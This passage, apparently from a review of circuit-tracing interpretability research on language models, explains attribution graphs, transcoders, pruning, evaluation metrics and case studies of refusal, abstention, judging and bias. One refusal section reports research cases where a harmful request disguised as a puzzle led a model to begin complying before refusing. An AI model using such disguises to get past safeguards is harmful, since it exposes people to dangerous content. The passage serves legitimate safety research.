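The first part, summed over layers, penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second, summed over all features, penalises feature activity. Here aᵢ is a feature's activation, dᵢ is all its decoder vectors joined together, and λ and c are settings the researchers choose. Because tanh levels off at 1, a strongly active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the penalty mainly limits how many features are active. More active features allow a better reconstruction but make the graph harder to read.

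The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) shortens the graph because each of its features can write to many layers. Models often strengthen the same information in layer after layer, and an ordinary transcoder, which covers a single layer, needs a new feature each time. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the CLT merged into features at the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it may hide steps that the original model takes.

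### The replacement model

The replacement model is the original model with every MLP output swapped for the CLT's reconstruction. Its attention heads work as usual. Small errors in early layers change the input to later ones, where the CLT receives activity unlike its training data. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded easy prompts by testing only those that the original model answered correctly with less than 80% confidence.

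A substitute that gives a different answer from the original model half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular decision, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt they study.

1. Run the original model on the prompt and save its activity.
2. Swap the MLP blocks for the CLT, as before.
3. Fix the attention patterns (the weights each head gives to earlier tokens) and the divisors used in normalisation at their saved values.
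4. At every layer and token, add an error term equal to the real MLP output minus the CLT's reconstruction.

The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, however bad the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is, because error terms make up the difference. Suppose an MLP block turns an input *x* into *x*², while the transcoder has learned to output 2*x*. If *x* is 3 on the prompt, the block outputs 9 and the transcoder outputs 6, so the error term is 3. A transcoder that always output zero would match just as well, with an error term of 9. If a researcher then changes *x* to 4, the block outputs 16, but the first transcoder and its fixed error term give 8 + 3 = 11.

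The local replacement model's exact match with the original model is therefore not evidence that the two share a mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. They test the mechanism separately, by changing features and checking whether the original model responds as the graph predicts.

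### Nodes and edges

Freezing attention and normalisation leaves only one kind of nonlinear step, the threshold that decides whether a feature is active. Everything between one feature and the next is multiplication and addition, so each influence has an exact size. The graph has four kinds of node: the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active features at each token, the error terms and the possible outputs. The weight of an edge from a source feature s to a target t is

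A(s → t) = aₛ · w(s → t)

where aₛ is the source's activation and w is the virtual weight. The virtual weight adds up every route from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector, whether directly through the residual stream or through the frozen attention heads. One backward pass from the target gives all its incoming edges. These add up to the target's pre-activation, which is its value before the threshold (in transcoders with bias terms, a constant is added as well). EAP's gradients only estimate the effect of patching an edge, but these weights are exact for the local replacement model.

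For example, a model given the prompt "Is Lyon in France?" might have a logit difference of 2.0 between "yes" and "no". In the invented graph below, a "match" feature with a threshold of 2.5 activates when the prompt names a city and the country it is in.

| Source | Target | Activation × virtual weight | Edge | Influence on the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "French city" feature | "match" feature | 4.0 × 0.40 | 1.6 | 24% |
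| "France" feature | "match" feature | 3.0 × 0.40 | 1.2 | 18% |
| "surname" feature | "match" feature | 1.0 × −0.50 | −0.5 | 7.5% |
| Early error node | "match" feature | | 0.7 | 10.5% |
| "match" feature | logit difference | 3.0 × 0.40 | 1.2 | 60% |
| "agreement" feature | logit difference | 1.0 × 0.50 | 0.5 | 25% |
| Late error node | logit difference | | 0.3 | 15% |

The first four edges add up to 3.0 (1.6 + 1.2 − 0.5 + 0.7). This is above the threshold, so the "match" feature has an activation of 3.0 and contributes 1.2 to the logit difference. A general tendency to agree contributes 0.5 and the late error node 0.3, bringing the total to 2.0.

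An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the trace stops there. The early error node supplies less than a quarter of the "match" feature's pre-activation, but without it the total would be 2.3, below the threshold. The feature would switch off and the logit difference would fall to 0.8. The graph can therefore account for most of the feature's input without explaining why the feature is active.

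Error nodes sometimes hide what caused a decision. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, using scrambled spelling, and it refused. The graph contained features related to refusal, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph did not show what had triggered the refusal. The CLT's training data probably included little text of this kind.

The graph also does not show why a head took information from a particular token, a limitation it shares with relevance patching with fixed attention weights. By default it includes only active features, so it omits any feature that others suppressed, even one that would have reversed the model's answer had it been active.

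### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues calculate each node's influence on the output. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total for its target, so that each node's incoming edges sum to 1. If A is the matrix of these shares, then

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

gives the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length (I is the identity matrix). In the Lyon graph, the "French city" feature provides 1.6 of the 4.0 units, ignoring signs, that reach the "match" feature. That is 40%, and the "match" feature has 60% of the influence on the output, so the "French city" feature has 24%. Since the signs are gone, influence measures how much a node matters and not which answer it favours.

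The algorithm ranks the nodes and keeps the top ones until they account for about 80% of all influence. It then keeps the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. If the seven sources in the table were the whole graph, their influences would add up to 160%, and the algorithm would keep the "match", "agreement", "French city" and "France" features, which together have 127%. It would remove both error nodes, including the one without which the "match" feature would not pass its threshold. Ameisen and colleagues count removed nodes as errors when they score how complete a pruned graph is.

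Pruning typically reduces the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold. Researchers choose the pruning thresholds. For one prompt about an acronym, keeping 95% of the influence left 236 nodes, while the default of 80% left 55.

Researchers then label the features, mostly by reading the texts on which each one is most active, and group similar ones into supernodes. In one example, the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features responded to different forms of the word "digital" and fed the same later features. Only the word's first letter mattered here, so Ameisen and colleagues merged the three into one supernode. Grouping is also necessary because CLT features can be narrower than the concept a researcher has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and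 no single feature was active on all of them.

Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping of features, but no method covered all their cases, so they did it by hand. This leaves room for judgement and error. One box in their graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. In graphs for addition, they at first thought that one feature represented any sum ending in 5, but it represented adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. They could correct this because they were able to test the feature on every pair of two-digit numbers. A feature labelled "harmful request" can't be tested on every relevant input. They also chose not to measure whether the simplified diagrams are sufficient to produce the output, because the diagrams often omit parts that are necessary but uninteresting.

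### Open tools and replications

Anthropic's models are closed, but other researchers can now apply the method to open ones. Hanna and colleagues' circuit-tracer library builds, prunes and displays attribution graphs, and lets users change features and see the effect. It works with Gemma, Llama and Qwen models of up to 14 billion parameters. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, also lets users make graphs for two of these models without writing code.

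By default, the library traces the most likely next tokens, but it can trace a logit difference instead, which suits binary decisions. A graph for "yes" alone includes everything that raised the logit of "yes", even if it raised "no" by the same amount. In a graph for the difference, equal effects on the two logits cancel.

Hanna and colleagues used the library to repeat an Anthropic result on Gemma-2-2B, a small open Google model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model outputs "Austin", and the graph has features for Texas between the prompt and the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and strengthened features for California, the most likely answer became "Sacramento".

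Other groups have rebuilt the method independently. In their introduction to a joint write-up by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath present attribution graphs as a source of hypotheses that still need testing. The write-up reports that the replications reproduced many of the original findings, and that users had already generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. It also reports that in many cases there were too many error nodes to trace the important circuits. It calls the graphs "execution traces" because a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general.

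The main obstacle for outsiders is training the transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours to train on an H100, a high-end AI chip. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released a library that makes this training easier. They trained a CLT with about a million features for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100s. The library then passes the trained CLT to circuit-tracer to make the graphs. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traced circuits in Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, and reports that there is little work on feature circuits in large models because few open transcoders exist for these models.

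### Tracing neurons without a substitute

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced single MLP neurons without a second network. They mainly tested how the open model Llama 3.1 8B chooses between a singular and a plural verb in sentences such as "The parents are". They ranked the neurons by their effect on the logit difference, kept the top ones, and set the rest to their average activity.

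Arora and colleagues made two changes that let circuits of neurons perform at least as well as circuits of sparse autoencoder features of the same size. Earlier comparisons had used the output of the whole MLP block, which mixes its neurons' contributions together. The first change was to use each neuron's own activation, before the mixing, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The second was to rank the neurons with relevance patching instead of integrated gradients. About 200 neurons were then enough to reproduce almost the full logit difference on new sentences, and ablating them removed almost all of it.

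Neuron circuits have no error nodes, because neurons are the model's own parts. The ranking method still freezes attention patterns and normalisation, but Arora and colleagues tested the finished circuits on the original model. Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons did clearly worse than CLT features. Arora and colleagues say that comparison only removed weakly active neurons and did not use gradients to select the important ones. Their own measurements compare neurons with sparse autoencoders, not with CLTs, and verb agreement is a simple task.

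A small set of neurons can still have too many connections to show in a readable diagram. When Arora and colleagues pruned connections instead of neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to keep more than 80% of the logit difference. For the question about Dallas, they found 257 important neurons in the chat version of the model and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These 23 fell into six groups that matched the ones Anthropic had reported in a different model. The match is encouraging, but the team were trying to replicate that study, and picking neurons by hand makes a match easier to find.

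A follow-up, *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), automates this step. It groups neurons that depend on the same words and affect the outputs in similar ways, and a language model then describes each group. A second model tests each description by using it to predict the group's effects. For eight groups in the state-capitals task, the model-written descriptions predicted effects on the output better than human-written ones did, with an average correlation of 0.81 against 0.65. The two were about equally good at predicting which words the groups depended on.

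In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 open transcoders and found that many features closely copy a single neuron. In late layers, these copies account for around half of all feature activity. The other features vary more between training runs and match the real MLP's response to small changes less well, which suggests that some of them are products of the transcoder's training rather than parts of the model's computation.

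Transcoders still have an advantage for narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect particular two-word phrases and checked whether each unit responded most strongly to the right phrase. Transcoder features did so for 75.6% of phrases, and neurons for almost none. Neurons were about as interpretable as features when strongly active, but at lower activity they responded to several unrelated things.

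## What have traced circuits shown about particular decisions?

Researchers have traced circuits for a handful of decisions, such as whether to answer a question, whether to refuse a request and which option to choose. These circuits typically explain only some of the steps behind a decision. The published cases are also a favourable sample. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe successful examples from their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they estimate that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

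### Answering or declining

Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't recognize the name Michael Batkin. If a user asks which sport he plays, it begins its reply with an apology and declines to answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced the start of that apology. In their graph, features related to sport push the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features pushes it more strongly towards the apology. Features active in almost any conversation with a user help activate the "can't answer" group, so declining appears to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names also help activate it.

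Recognising a name switches this default off. When the same question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" and "known answer" features suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball". Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by changing features in the original model, and also applied it to questions about research papers. With no features changed, the model declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study, but it credited the better-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper he did not write.

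| Question | Change to the features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Strengthen "known answer" | Names a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Jordan's sport | Suppress "known answer" | Sometimes outputs words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Jordan's sport | Activate "unknown name" | Does not decline |
| A paper by Batson | Strengthen "known answer" | Makes up an answer |
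| A paper by Karpathy | Suppress "known answer" | Declines, if the change is large enough |

The Karpathy case is especially useful because it suggests why the model made a real error. Some "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised the name, although it had not learned about the papers. But the third row does not fit this explanation. Lindsey and colleagues also had to make large changes relative to the features' normal activity to get interesting effects, and they concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

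Strengthening a feature also provides only limited evidence that the model normally relies on it. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) reports that adding an "unknown entity" feature to a model's activity raised the number of abstentions from 132 to 316 on 400 questions about entities the model was not expected to know. The model therefore responds to the feature when researchers add it at high strength, but it might rely on something else when it declines without this intervention.

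### Features that stay off

An attribution graph of the answer "Basketball" would not normally show that features for declining to answer had been switched off. By default, these graphs omit inactive features, because their influence is zero. They also omit whatever switched those features off, unless it also affected something active.

In an invented example, a "can't answer" feature switches on when its total input exceeds 1. The conversation format always contributes 3, and recognising a name subtracts from that.

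| Name | Format | Recognition | Total | "Can't answer" feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 3 | 0 | 3 | On |
| Familiar, but answer unknown | 3 | −2.5 | 0.5 | Off |
| Familiar, and answer known | 3 | −4 | −1 | Off |

In both of the lower rows, the model answers, and the graph of that answer contains neither the 3 nor the negative number that cancelled it. A reader of the graph would see how the model chose basketball but not why it answered at all. Lindsey and colleagues could find the suppression because they had already identified the "can't answer" features on the Batkin question and traced backwards from them on the Jordan question.

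The same gap affects their work on refusals of harmful requests. In one example, the model declined to write an advertisement for using two cleaning products together, because the mixture gives off a toxic gas. The model would advertise either product separately, so refusing required it to combine two facts. Lindsey and colleagues then looked for a general pattern across 200 varied harmful prompts and found several dozen features that were consistently influential when the model refused. Features for particular dangers helped activate features for harmful requests in general, which promoted a refusal.

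The features for particular dangers responded mostly to ordinary text, while those for harmful requests responded mostly to conversations with the assistant. Few refusal features appeared when the researchers trained feature dictionaries only on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that the model learns about particular dangers in its initial training and that later training connects these to refusal, but they did not test this by following the model through training.

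In one case, a user disguised the key word of a harmful request as a puzzle. The model solved the puzzle, began to comply, and refused only in the next sentence. According to the graph, the model had assembled the word letter by letter without first representing its meaning, which explains why it did not refuse immediately. The graph could not explain why the refusal features stayed off once the whole word was in the text.

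Lindsey and colleagues compared the graph with one for an undisguised request and searched by hand for relevant features. They guessed that the model had not yet connected the word with the instruction to explain how to make what it named. When they strengthened a feature for that combination to ten times the level it reached later, the model could refuse immediately. This supports their guess, but they would not have reached it from the graph alone.

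The graph also left out the main route by which a new sentence enables refusal, which depends on changes in attention. The model had refused at the start of a new sentence, so the researchers suppressed features that mark new sentences. With attention patterns frozen, the model mostly refused more directly, but when attention could respond to the change, the model continued to comply.

### Choosing between options

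Attention matters even more in multiple-choice questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers "B" when asked in what year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The original attribution graph had a direct edge from the "B" in the list of options to the "B" in the answer. It showed that the model copied the letter, but it could not explain why the model copied "B" rather than "A" or "C", because that depended on which tokens the attention heads attended to, and the method held attention fixed.

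Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain attention. Before a head distributes its attention, it gives each earlier position a score. This score depends on the residual stream at the position that is looking, x(q), and at the position it might look at, x(k):

score = x(q)ᵀ W x(k) = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ (fᵢᵀ W fⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

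W is a fixed matrix belonging to the head. Each stream is approximately a sum of features, where f is a feature's direction and a is its activation, so the score is approximately a sum of contributions from pairs of features. For example, suppose a feature for "a multiple-choice answer comes next" has an activation of 2, a "correct answer" feature on option B has an activation of 3, and the weight for this pair is 0.5. The pair then adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to B's score. Attention grows exponentially with the score, so if A, B and C are otherwise equal and no other position receives attention, B receives about 20 times as much attention as either A or C, or 91% of the total.

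Kamath and colleagues also calculated how much each head contributed to each edge, which identified the heads worth examining. In the question about the war, a fairly small group of heads did the copying. These heads usually attended to correct answers on any prompt, and did so more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers then changed the input to these heads, weakening the "correct answer" features on B and adding them to A or C, and the model's answer changed accordingly. The new graph therefore traces the choice of letter to features that mark 1945 as correct.

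It is less clear how the model reaches that judgement. The "correct answer" features seem to combine features for 1945 as the end of the war with features for the question itself, but error nodes obscured the inputs from other words. For the new method, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream to keep the number of attention paths manageable. As a result, edges that pass through MLP blocks are no longer linear, so they may be harder to interpret or may apply only to the prompt in question.

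Kamath and colleagues studied a model that answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Some attention heads, which they called concordance heads, attended from "yellow" to "banana" because the two matched. Others, called discordance heads, attended from "red" to "banana" because the two clashed. Each group then activated different features, which led to "Yes" or "No". The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of that.

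When Kamath and colleagues replaced a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads, attention shifted from one group to the other and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling up the output of a single head could also reverse the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" took a larger change than the reverse, perhaps because several checks have to succeed before the model accepts a statement. The same heads distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23, again without clear signs that the model first calculated the sum. The researchers do not yet know what other properties these heads can check.

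### Verdicts that change with the answer format

Many developers use language models to grade other models' output. Such a judge can give inconsistent verdicts when the answer format changes. For example, the open model Gemma-3-12B rated two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They used position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP) on five tasks: judging grammar, whether one sentence follows from another, similarity, the sentiment of reviews, and the quality of responses.

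They measured faithfulness using the expected rating, which is the sum of each possible rating multiplied by its probability. They ran the model on the corrupted prompt, restored the highest-ranked edges to their clean values, and calculated how much of the difference in expected rating between the two prompts this recovered.

In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 edges recovered nearly all of the difference for the median pair of prompts, while restoring random edges recovered almost nothing. Five edges were enough for response quality in Gemma-3-27B. However, restoring clean values is a lenient test, and the five edges may only carry a verdict computed elsewhere in the model. The method failed for reviews and response quality in Gemma-3-12B, where recovery stayed near zero, and gave weaker results on two tasks in Llama-3.1-8B.

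Feldhus and colleagues studied the effect of format by tracing one circuit for ratings and another for labels such as "Yes" and "No". They called the shared part the Latent Evaluator and the remainder Task Formatters. On the grammar task in Gemma-3-12B, 3 of the 17 heads they analysed were in both circuits, 9 were only in the ratings circuit and 5 were only in the label circuit. They propose that the shared part computes a stable judgement and that the separate parts sometimes distort it before it reaches the output.

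They tested this by recording the shared part's activity on a prompt that called for the top rating, then inserting that activity into a prompt that called for a negative label. If the shared part carries the judgement, the label should become positive. The table gives the percentage of cases in which it did. An asterisk marks results from 26 or fewer pairs of prompts.

| Model | Grammar | Sentence follows | Similarity | Reviews | Response quality |
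|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100* | 99.1 | 100 | 66.4 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.7* | 4.0 | 5.1 | 31.2 | 41.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.0* | 4.2 | – | 0 | 22.2* |
| Gemma-3-12B | 14.9 | 3.7 | 50.0 | 0 | 7.7* |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0 | 0.7 | 96.8 | 1.1 | 5.3* |

The explanation works well for Qwen2.5-7B, but in the other four models most verdicts changed in only two of the 19 combinations tested. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to the formatters. When the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, for instance, the inserted signal may be spread too thinly across the three possible labels to determine the output. Yet Qwen2.5-7B changed its label almost every time on that task. The researchers acknowledge that the inserted activity may instead have been specific to the rating format, but they favour their own account, partly because changing a single direction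 in the same components could still shift the output where inserting the whole pattern did not.

They also checked whether the shared part is used for anything besides judgement. In four models, removing it destroyed the ratings but, with one exception, harmed performance on knowledge tests less than removing an equal number of random components. The exception was Gemma-3-12B, where accuracy on clinical knowledge fell from 79% to 18%, compared with about 56% after random removal. The shared judgement circuit is therefore more separate from the components needed for knowledge tests in some models than in others.

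### Anchoring

An irrelevant number can pull a model's estimate towards it, as it does with people, an effect called anchoring. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) traced this effect in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using both the base versions and the instruction-tuned versions, which are trained further to follow requests. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options. Before each question, they placed a sentence about a slot machine containing a low or high number that was also one of the options. In the comparison prompt, they replaced the number with a string of Xs.

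They measured the logit of the correct option minus the logit of the option that matched the irrelevant number. The irrelevant number reduced this difference in all four models. However, the two options came from a list of nine, and the models did not reliably show anchoring with shorter lists. The instruction-tuned Qwen model moved in the expected direction for both low and high numbers on 66% of questions with nine options, but on only 2% with two.

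Circuits made of edges recovered the anchoring effect much better than circuits made of whole components. Owusu and colleagues averaged recovery over circuits of many sizes, on a scale from 0 to 1. With integrated gradients, edge circuits scored between 0.915 and 0.971 across the four models, while component circuits scored between 0.602 and 0.714. This suggests that anchoring depends on particular connections rather than a few "biased" components, although edges also allow a finer selection. Small circuits can recover much less than the average. For low numbers in the instruction-tuned Llama model, the average was 0.915, but the top 5% of edges recovered only 0.408.

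Within each model, the circuits for low and high numbers shared about two thirds of their top edges, and each worked almost as well for the other case. Base and instruction-tuned versions of a model shared nearly as many edges, but their small circuits did not always transfer. In the base Qwen model with low numbers, the top 5% of edges recovered 0.917 of the effect, while the same number of edges chosen in the instruction-tuned version recovered only 0.291. Circuits with many edges in common can therefore perform very differently, and researchers may need to trace a circuit again after further training.

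### Lending, hiring, medicine and moral dilemmas

Golgoon, Filom and Kannan (2024), researchers at the American credit card company Discover Financial Services, made an early attempt to apply these methods to lending. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models with Applications to the Financial Services*, they asked GPT-2 small whether customers' complaints described violations of fair-lending law. On average, the logit of "Yes" was 0.81 higher than that of "No". This difference built up gradually through the layers, and MLP blocks contributed a large part of it.

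Golgoon and colleagues gave a model a prompt describing a man with a credit score of 600 who qualified for a loan of $80,000 and a woman with the same income and a score of 800 who qualified for only $40,000. They asked the model whether this was a gender-based violation. In the corrupted prompt, both applicants were men. The model favoured "Yes" for the original prompt and "No" for the corrupted one. Using patching, they identified several attention heads in the last three layers that pushed towards or away from "Yes".

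These heads may have nothing to do with the law. The prompts differ only in a name and the matching pronoun, so patching finds whatever responds to that difference. Golgoon and colleagues averaged their results over four prompts and left tracing a complete circuit to future work. The task was to flag possible violations, not to decide on loans. GPT-2 small was also already an old and weak model in 2024.

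Goel, Das and Chopra (2026), in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, instead trained a model small enough to study closely, with two layers and about 104,000 parameters. It predicts people's choices in the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare. Its input is a list of the kinds and numbers of characters on each side, rather than text. It matched 77% of the choices. Adding a pregnant woman to one side raised the model's preference for sparing that side by about 12 percentage points, while adding a criminal lowered it by about 10.

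Goel and colleagues trained a mask to find the neurons behind these preferences and selected 45 of the 256 in the second layer's MLP block. The activity of these neurons predicted which side a simple scoring rule derived from the model would favour with 95% accuracy. But ablating them reduced the model's agreement with that rule only from 92.1% to 90.8%. Always predicting the more common side would match the rule 77.7% of the time, so the neurons accounted for about 8% of the model's advantage over that baseline. The model hardly depended on these neurons, even though the information was easy to read from them. Even a complete circuit would describe a purpose-built model of survey answers, with no language and only 23 kinds of character.

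Newer work on lending uses more capable models but does not trace circuits. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) tested Gemma-3-12B on 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typically Black or White. The approval rates were almost identical, at 27.13% and 27.27%. The researchers then calculated the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two groups. Adding 40 times this difference to the middle layers turned almost all of 32 approvals for White-associated names into denials. Shifting the activity in the opposite direction for denied applications had little effect.

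Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model retains racial information that could affect its decisions but normally suppresses it. As a check, they used differences between names associated with the same race. These were much less effective, but they were also much smaller, so part of the contrast may come from the size of the change rather than its content. They could not link the effect to particular features with sparse autoencoders, and they did not identify a path from name to decision. They also note that lenders do not normally use language models as stand-alone credit models.

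A circuit for approval or denial would miss some kinds of unfairness. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on real mortgage applications, changing whether the property was in a minority neighbourhood. When a model denied both versions of an application, it gave more and different reasons for the minority-neighbourhood version. This happened even in a model whose decisions hardly differed between the two versions. The logit difference between "approve" and "deny" contains no information about these reasons.

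The evidence on hiring also does not identify a circuit. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared 29 models across 177 occupations. Instruction-tuned models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others. Inside Olmo-3-32B, an open model, the researchers measured how instruction tuning changed each group's effect on the decision from layer to layer. In the final layer, the change favoured women and Black candidates and counted against disabled ones. These measurements show where in the model the groups diverge, but not which components cause the divergence.

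Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a follow-up question about a pregnant patient. Given a description of the patient, the model suggested asking about visual disturbances. The path in the graph ran through features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the description did not name. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, a sign of its alternative diagnosis, a disorder of the biliary system. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses this case as possible evidence of understanding. The test supports the claim that the model used pre-eclampsia as an intermediate step on this one prompt, but it does not establish how the model would reach a yes-or-no decision about treatment, or whether a patient's race would affect that decision. *Tracing the Latent Threads*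 (2026), which examines neurons that respond to race and ethnicity in tasks including clinical risk, notes that researchers have rarely applied such tools systematically to demographic bias.

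## How much of a model's behaviour does a traced circuit account for?

The share of a model's behaviour that a circuit accounts for depends on how it is measured. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested the published 26-head circuit for the two-name task (IOI) in GPT-2 small, with all other attention heads set to their average activity. The circuit recovered 95.6% of the model's average logit difference (the 87% reported by Wang and colleagues was calculated differently). Its choice matched the model's on 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those that it got wrong. Percentages for other circuits measure different things, such as the share of influence within an attribution graph, so a higher percentage doesn't necessarily mean a fuller explanation.

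### Shares of an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues built a replacement model for their 18-layer model, and it chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. This is the best-known figure for attribution graphs. Matching the original's next token is a strict test of the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), because an error anywhere in the computation can change the output. But the figure does not measure the graphs themselves, which come from the local replacement model.

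For the graphs, Ameisen and colleagues measure how much of the influence on the output comes from features and how much from error nodes. They use two scores:

- Completeness looks at each node's inputs separately. It is the share of inputs that come from features or from the words of the prompt, not from error nodes. Nodes with more influence on the output count for more.
- Replacement looks at whole paths. It is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the words of the prompt without ending at an error node.

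In the invented graph for "Is Lyon in France?", error nodes supply 15% of the input to the logit difference and 17.5% of the input to the "match" feature. Suppose the other four features get all their input from the words. The output has a weight of 1, the "match" feature 0.60 and the other four features 0.745 together, so the scores are

Completeness = (1 × 0.85 + 0.60 × 0.825 + 0.745 × 1) / (1 + 0.60 + 0.745) = 0.89

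Replacement = 1 − 0.15 − 0.105 = 0.745

The replacement score is lower than the completeness score because losses multiply along a path. If every node in a chain gets 80% of its input from features or words, completeness is 0.80 however long the chain is, while replacement falls to 0.64 after two steps and 0.41 after four.

This probably explains the difference between two kinds of transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues list a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 for their largest cross-layer transcoder, with a graph for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via" as the example. For single-layer transcoders with the same total number of features, which produce longer paths, they list 0.78 and 0.37.

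Pruning lowers completeness further. On a prompt about an acronym, completeness was 0.87 for a graph of 236 nodes, 0.70 for the default 55 nodes and 0.58 for 27 nodes. The simplified diagrams leave out even more, and Ameisen and colleagues give no completeness score for them.

Draye and colleagues later reported higher scores for open models, with a completeness of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The models and prompts differ from Anthropic's, so the higher scores are not clear evidence of progress. Their CLTs also explained only about 70 to 80% of the variance in the activity they were trained to reproduce, which is a reason not to read 0.95 as the share of the computation explained.

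The scores can also change with how a user groups the features, even if the model stays the same. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), the versions of the scores on the Neuronpedia website count only features that the user has put into groups. If a user grouped only the "French city", "France" and "match" features in the Lyon graph, the replacement score would fall from 0.745 to 0.42.

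Even a graph with perfect scores would leave out part of the explanation, because error nodes don't account for the fixed attention patterns or the missing inactive features. This may be one reason Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of their prompts for Claude 3.5 Haiku. That figure reflects the researchers' judgement of how useful the graphs were, not a measured share of the computation.

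### A circuit for a single question

Researchers can also trace the answer to one question without a replacement model. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) looked for small sets of connections among a model's own heads and MLP blocks that reproduce its response to a single prompt. Many of their prompts were multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark. To corrupt these prompts, they kept the answer options but replaced the question with "Which is the most possible answer?". The circuit therefore covers what the question itself adds to the model's choice.

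They found the usual faithfulness score unreliable for single questions and replaced it with normalized deviation faithfulness (NDF):

NDF(C) = 1 − min( |L(M, q) − L(C, q)| / |L(M, q) − L(M, q′)|, 1 )

Here M is the model, C is the circuit, and q and q′ are the original and corrupted questions. L measures preference for the correct answer. In most of the tests, it is the logit of the correct option minus the average logit of the others. In the Lyon example, the model's logit difference is 2.0 on the original prompt and zero on the corrupted one, so circuits with differences of 1.5 and 2.5 both have an NDF of 0.75. The usual score would be 75% for the first circuit and 125% for the second.

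The usual score is least reliable when the corrupted question barely changes the model's preference, because it then divides by a small number. On one marketing question, L, measured in probabilities, was −0.04 for the model, −0.16 for the model on the corrupted question and 0.10 for the circuit. The usual score was 215%, which implies more than complete success, but NDF was 0 because the circuit's L was further from the model's than the corrupted run's was.

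Standard methods gave poor circuits for single questions, so Wu and Barez used best-of-N sampling:

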